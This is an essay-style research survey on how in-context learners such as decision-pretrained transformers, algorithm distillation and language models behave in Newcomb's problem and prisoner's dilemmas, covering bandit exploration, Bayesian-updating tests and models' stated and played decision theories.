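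### An ordinary bandit learner in Newcomb's problem

A DPT trained only on ordinary bandits has no label that addresses Newcomb's problem, but we can work out what an exact one would do. Assume that

- it is an exact posterior sampler, and every arm in training had a fixed average payout,
- the predictor reads its true probability of one-boxing in every round, and
- its record starts with ten pulls of each box at p = 1/2, with typical results.

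The starting averages are 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. The system takes this as evidence that two-boxing is the better arm, so p drops close to 0 and two-boxing starts to pay only 5. If it two-boxed for the next ninety rounds, its average for two-boxing would be

(10 × 10 + 90 × 5) / 100 = 5.5.

The average for one-boxing would still be 5, based on ten pulls made when p was higher. The gap has nearly closed, so a posterior sampler would not stay near p = 0 for that long. If payouts in its training bandits had a standard deviation of 5 and it had no strong prior expectations about the averages, it would now give one-boxing a probability of about 0.38.

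This does not lead to lasting one-boxing. At p = 0.38, one-boxing pays 3.8 on average, below its recorded average of 5, and two-boxing pays 8.8, above its recorded 5.5. Further rounds widen the gap between the two recorded averages again, and p falls. In practice, the system would start trying one-boxing earlier, at a lower p, when it would pay even less. Ten rounds of one-boxing at p = 0.1 would lower its average from 5 to about 3. As p falls, the average for one-boxing moves towards 0 and the average for two-boxing towards 5.

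The system two-boxes and earns about half of what it could. A causal decision theorist would make the same choice based on what its action can cause. The posterior sampler instead relies on the assumption that each arm has a fixed average payoff, which was true of every training task but is false here. Against a predictor of actions with 90% accuracy, the same system would find average payoffs of 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, and would one-box.

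Trained DPTs are not exact posterior samplers, and the order of results can affect their choices. A network that gave more weight to recent payouts would respond differently from an exact sampler when the payout for two-boxing dropped. This example therefore illustrates a mechanism and doesn't predict what any existing network would do.

### Overseers with a decision theory of their own

The labeller's influence on a DPT resembles that of an overseer who scores an agent's actions. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses agents that choose whatever they expect an overseer to score highest. The overseer needs a decision theory to evaluate actions, and the agent needs one to choose the action with the highest expected score. Whose decision theory determines the choice depends on what the overseer can observe.

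Take Newcomb's problem with the usual sums and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Suppose first that the overseer sees how much money the agent made. The score then depends only on the money, so the overseer's own decision theory makes no difference. An evidential agent takes one box because it expects more money from doing so, while a causal agent takes both.

Now suppose that the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. A causal overseer assumes that the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever option the agent takes, so she scores two-boxing $1,000 higher. An agent that knows how the overseer scores will pick the option with the higher score, whichever decision theory it follows, so the overseer's decision theory determines the choice.

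A causal overseer agrees that once the agent has taken one box, the best estimate of its winnings is $900,000. But if she reports this estimate as the score, she trains the agent to one-box, which she considers irrational. To train it to two-box, she has to report a number she doesn't believe.

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and doesn't study how it learns one, but the analysis suggests a comparison with DPT and AD. A DPT's labels are like scores from an overseer who sees only the action, because the loss compares the network's output with the labeller's choice and doesn't use payoffs. If the training data include Newcomb-like tasks, the DPT should therefore learn the labeller's standard for choosing in them. AD's source algorithm is more like an agent whose overseer sees the money, because it learns from the payoffs it receives, so its own way of evaluating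 actions matters. The comparison is loose, since a DPT imitates labels and does not choose actions to maximise a score.

### Agents that evaluate whole policies

Designers who want an agent to one-box against a predictor of policies can build this into its decision rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and then choose the policy with the best worst-case result, whereas an ordinary Bayesian gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them.

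Their Newcomb's problem has 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque box. A predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A policy therefore earns

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

This rises with p if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, or when accuracy is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it.

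Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it calculated the value of each policy on a list of candidates, so it didn't learn this behavior. Because everything was known, its worst-case rule had no real uncertainty to handle, and any agent that compared whole policies in the same way would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues argue that EDT one-boxes here for the wrong reason, but the experiment can't show this because EDT and the agent make the same choice.

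Their experiments with trap bandits did involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm sometimes also costs 1,000. Aryal and colleagues made 99% of worlds risky and compared agents with different beliefs:

| Agent | Belief that the world is risky | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | No probability | 9.6 | 4% |
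| Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |

Changing the prior affected Thompson sampling's results far more than changing the method did when the prior was correct. A greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior had the same median regret and catastrophe rate as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 1.6 for Thompson sampling with the correct prior.

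An exact DPT has the pretraining distribution as its prior, so one trained with 1% risky worlds and used where 99% are risky should do about as badly as the Thompson sampler in the last row. Its designers could make it more cautious by adding risky worlds to its training, or by having the labeller name the lower-paying arm even in safe worlds. With enough training, the second change would produce a network that avoids the better-paying arm regardless of the record, because that arm would never appear as a label.

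## How far the results carry over to language models

Like DPT and AD models, language models are transformers that learn from their input without changing their weights. When they work as agents, that input includes a growing record of their own actions. But developers train language models on different data, with different targets and in more stages, and most of these differences weaken the case for applying the DPT and AD findings to them.

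### What changes between a DPT and a language model

People who write text usually know things that the text leaves out. Someone who writes that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers has probably seen the menu, so a good predictor of text should treat that sentence as evidence about the menu. The same sentence is not evidence when the model wrote it as a guess. Ortega and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined fast-food chatbot that goes back to offering cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. This is the self-delusion described earlier, which a DPT avoids because its training data are compliant. In this respect, a language model is more like DPT-Exp, the network that learned from an expert's records, than like an exact DPT.

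Nor does anyone label ordinary text with the best action. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the target is whatever the author wrote next. A perfect predictor would compute

M(next words | text) = the sum over possible authors of P(author | text) × P(author writes those words | text),

where "author" includes what the author knows. An exact AD network computes the same kind of average, but over the behaviour of one source algorithm instead of a crowd of writers. Suppose a story describes a gambler whose first pull of arm A failed, and in a quarter of such stories the gambler tries A again. The model will continue the story that way a quarter of the time, whatever the probability that A is the best arm. This weakens the analogy with DPT, whose exploration depends on best-action labels, and leaves a looser analogy with AD.

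After pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that complete a task. Minimizing the loss then no longer means matching posterior probabilities. In the two-task example, a network rewarded for the payout of one more pull would learn to pick B every time after a failed pull of A, whereas log loss trains it to pick A one time in five. Rewarding the total payout over many pulls could teach the network to explore again, including by pulling an informative arm that is never the best.

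Some of the earlier results about decision dispositions apply more closely to language models when they are trained with reinforcement learning. The network in AD could acquire a reinforcement learner's disposition only by copying it. During this stage of a language model's training, the outer optimiser is itself a reinforcement learner, so payoffs can shape the model's disposition without copying.

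Finally, a DPT chooses an action from its record in a single forward pass, while a language model can write pages of reasoning first. It can calculate averages, follow an algorithm described in the prompt, or work out what a named decision theory recommends. This difference may weaken the analogy for decision dispositions more than any other, because the model's choice can depend on which argument it happens to write down.

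### Exploration in bandits

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can large language models explore in-context?* whether language models explore without special training. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) cites their work and a later paper for the finding that language models often act greedily in bandits: they keep choosing arms that have already given rewards and try the others too little. Models such as GPT-4 did better with some prompts.

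This shows that a transformer trained to predict text doesn't automatically explore well. It doesn't contradict the theory of DPTs, because the models' training met almost none of the theory's conditions.

To improve exploration, researchers have fine-tuned language models on UCB's choices, which amounts to algorithm distillation with a pretrained network. They have also trained them with reinforcement learning on bandits, as in RL². According to *When Greedy Wins*, earlier studies suggest that both methods improve exploration on tasks like those in training, and that imitation does so more consistently.

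The paper then examines whether lower average regret means that a model has learned a robust way to explore. It compares the trained models' choice patterns with those of untrained models, UCB and a greedy rule. It found a problem, described in its subtitle as an "emergent exploitation bias".

Average regret can hide such a bias because short tests favour hasty learners. Suppose the best arm's average reward is 0.2 higher than the next arm's, and a hasty learner gets stuck on the second-best arm in 5% of runs. Over 300 pulls, a stuck run has a regret of 60. If the other runs have a regret of 4 each, the hasty learner averages about 7, which beats a careful learner with a regret of 10 in every run. Over 3,000 pulls, a stuck run's regret is 600 and the hasty learner's average rises to about 34, while the careful learner's regret might reach only about 15.

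*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) instead has a language model carry out posterior sampling explicitly. In a five-armed bandit with rewards of 1 or 0, the system starts with a written prior under which every success rate is equally likely for each arm. In many trials, its supposedly random draw of success rates favoured whichever arm had succeeded most often, even when a parameter controlling the sampling was as high as 1.

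An exact Thompson sampler would be much less predictable. If one arm has succeeded on its only pull and the other four are untried, the sampler chooses the successful arm again only a third of the time. A language model that always samples its highest success rate for that arm is in effect following a greedy rule. A DPT avoids this problem because the network only has to output probabilities, and an ordinary program makes the random draw.

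These studies test only exploration. No payoff in them depends on a prediction of the model's choice, so a model that explores perfectly could still take either option in Newcomb's problem.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Chen and colleagues' martingale test of DPT variants follows earlier work on language models. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They showed each model a series of outcomes from a known distribution and had it generate more. The generated outcomes contain no new information, so a Bayesian model's predictions should not drift on average as those outcomes accumulate.

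After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients with a symptom and a disease.

Long series make this a demanding test. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues relied mostly on shorter series for this reason. On coin flips, the larger GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. The researchers suggest this may be because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained to follow instructions. If so, this later training made them less like the Bayesian predictor that pretraining would ideally produce.

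Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the shift. Fine-tuning with a penalty for drift also removed most of it, without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

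Another reply is that the test sets the wrong standard. Chlon and colleagues accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors and measure how much worse their predictions are as a result. After 256 examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 0.020 bits per prediction on coin flips compared with a Bayesian, and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.011. With four possible symbols, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures were calculated after mixing 1% of a uniform guess into the models' probabilities, which prevents very large losses. The models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

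These errors are small for prediction, but they could matter for choosing between arms. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 58% chance of heads loses only 0.02 bits. But if the same eight-point error raised the estimated payout rate of an arm that pays 50% of the time, that arm would look better than one that pays 55%.

Errors are larger on other tasks. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), models see examples of a hidden function on the numbers 0 to 15 and predict its next output. Their predictions imply a probability that the function is an involution, meaning that applying it twice returns the original number. GPT-4o's implied probability was off by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.004 for a transformer trained on this task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by about 0.50. The models still became more certain with more examples, and their probabilities moved in the right direction.

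Part of this gap may come from different priors. The purpose-trained network learned how common involutions were in its training data, while the language models had never trained on the task and had priors formed on other data. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat a small network trained on one family of tasks as a guide to how accurately a general model will update.

Written reasoning brings a further problem. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model rate how strongly a language model's output supported a claim at the start and end of its reasoning. They then fitted the line

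change in belief = M × initial belief + constant.

A Bayesian's M is zero because of the martingale property. A positive M means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already favoured. With M = 0.1, a model that starts at 80% moves up 5 percentage points more, on average, than one that starts at 30%.

He et al. found that M was often positive in forecasting, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers, across models from several companies. On questions with known answers, higher M went with lower accuracy. Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive values, because they would push M below zero. A first rating that was too high by chance would tend to be followed by a lower one. But models that hedge at the start and commit later could produce a positive M without ignoring any evidence.

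This finding matters for agents that reason before each action, because an agent may settle on an arm before it has enough evidence if an early guess biases its later reasoning. The martingale tests don't show whether a model one-boxes, since a perfect Bayesian can follow either CDT or EDT.

### Stated views on Newcomb-like problems

Most of the evidence on language models' decision theories comes from their answers to questions. Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of such questions in 2024, and Epoch AI now reports results on it as DTBench. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with objectively correct answers, and the benchmark's creators believe a perfect reasoner would score close to 100%. The original study found that models that did better on those questions were also more likely to favour EDT's recommendation when asked for their own view.

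Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. Accuracy and agreement with EDT both rose when the models had more computation for reasoning.

"Agreement with EDT" may be the wrong description, because most of the questions don't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. Both theories recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but their recommendations differ in some other problems.

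In one question in the dataset, an agent faces a possible scandal that would cost $150 million, and a perfect predictor may send the agent a letter to ask for $100 million. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because an agent that pays learns there is no scandal. FDT and CDT recommend refusing, because a habit of paying doesn't make scandals rarer and costs $100 million whenever the letter arrives.

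Mythos 5 refused to pay. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same option, and it always chose that option. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and disagreed with EDT, and it chose FDT's option 10 times. No expert checked whether the model had applied FDT correctly, and Anthropic notes that awareness of being tested may have influenced some answers.

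These results concern decision dispositions, but they don't show where the dispositions come from. A language model's training data probably includes many discussions of Newcomb's problem, and the model may be repeating the view that appeared most often or the one whose arguments it can best reconstruct. It may also give the answer it predicts its developer would prefer.

### Choices against a similar player

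A model that recommends cooperation in an essay may still defect when it plays. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten choices at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

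| Model | Choices as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate by somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% (in 70% of choices), then falls back to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

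In their written reasoning, the models often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. The same evidential reasoning appears in the earlier example of a possible twin, where cooperating has the higher expected payoff once a matching choice is likely enough. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as independent, as CDT would, and defected even when the score was 100%.

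Kundu and colleagues also used another model to label the arguments in this reasoning. Appeals to the model's own payoff were common at every level, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. This supports the interpretation that the model cooperated because it expected a higher payoff, rather than out of kindness towards a similar system.

Other results suggest a less principled disposition. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An evidential reasoner should ignore a meaningless score, but Gemini and Claude responded to scores that the prompt described as measuring only random noise. Such a reasoner also shouldn't be affected by how the prompt words a real score, but some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same relationship in terms of differences instead of similarity.

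The experiment comes closer to measuring behaviour than a questionnaire does, but the payoffs were still numbers in a prompt. They didn't change the models' weights, so the experiment can't show what the models would learn to do if they were trained on those payoffs.

### When payoffs change the weights

Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning may push models towards CDT, because many of its algorithms favour actions that cause high reward. A prisoner's dilemma between copies of one model, with the payoffs from the games in Weis and colleagues' experiment, shows how this could happen. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

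Suppose the developer runs the model ten times on the same prompt, and it cooperates in six runs. Each run's score is its average payoff against the other nine.

- A cooperating run meets five cooperators and four defectors, and scores (5 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 9 = 0.11.
- A defecting run meets six cooperators and three defectors, and scores (6 × 2) / 9 = 1.33.

Training then makes above-average runs more likely, so the model defects more. This continues until every run defects and scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated. The ordinary policy gradient fails in the same way in Newcomb's problem. Since the model reasons before it acts, training would also reinforce the arguments that led to defection, which could change the views it states elsewhere.

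As with the simpler learners, the same algorithm can produce a disposition to cooperate or to defect, depending on how the developer pairs the runs. If each run instead played a copy that used the same random numbers, the two would always make the same choice. Cooperating would score 1 and defecting 0, so training would teach cooperation. Such a copy is like a predictor that foresees the model's action, whereas an independent run is like one that knows only its policy.

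This calculation bears more directly on inheritance than anything else in this section because it links a training procedure to a disposition. It predicts the direction of the pressure in one simple setting, but the strength of that pressure in a large model with many other kinds of training is an empirical question.

### Should we extrapolate?

The case for extrapolating rests on mathematics that doesn't depend on network size. A network that minimises log loss on the choices of people who know more than it does will average over what those people might know. A reinforcement learner that assigns credit to actions while treating the prediction as fixed will undervalue one-boxing, whatever kind of network it trains. Small transformers are useful because researchers can calculate the right answer and see where the trained network departs from it. Some of the same departures also appear in language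 models, including drift under self-generated data and sensitivity to order.

The case against carrying the results over is that the small systems' behaviour followed from conditions that language models don't meet. The argument that a DPT must explore requires compliant data, best-action labels and sampling from the network's probabilities. The difference is even greater for Newcomb's problem. A DPT's choice there was undetermined because nothing in its training resembled the problem, whereas a language model's training contains the problem itself, decades of arguments about it and probably several rounds of deliberate shaping by its developer.

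It seems reasonable to carry over the mechanisms and leave the predictions behind.

The self-delusion results are a good reason to check whether a language-model agent treats its own guesses as evidence, but they don't show how often it will.

To test directly whether a language model inherits the decision disposition of an algorithm it imitates, one could fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model on ordinary bandit histories, one on histories from UCB and the other on histories from a policy-gradient learner. Both copies would then play Newcomb's problem as a repeated bandit, against a program that reads their probability of one-boxing. By the earlier calculations, the first copy should learn to one-box if it imitates UCB faithfully, and the second should drift towards two-boxing if it imitates the policy-gradient learner faithfully. If both copies instead made the choice that the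 original model recommends when asked about the problem, the pretraining text would matter more than the imitated algorithm.
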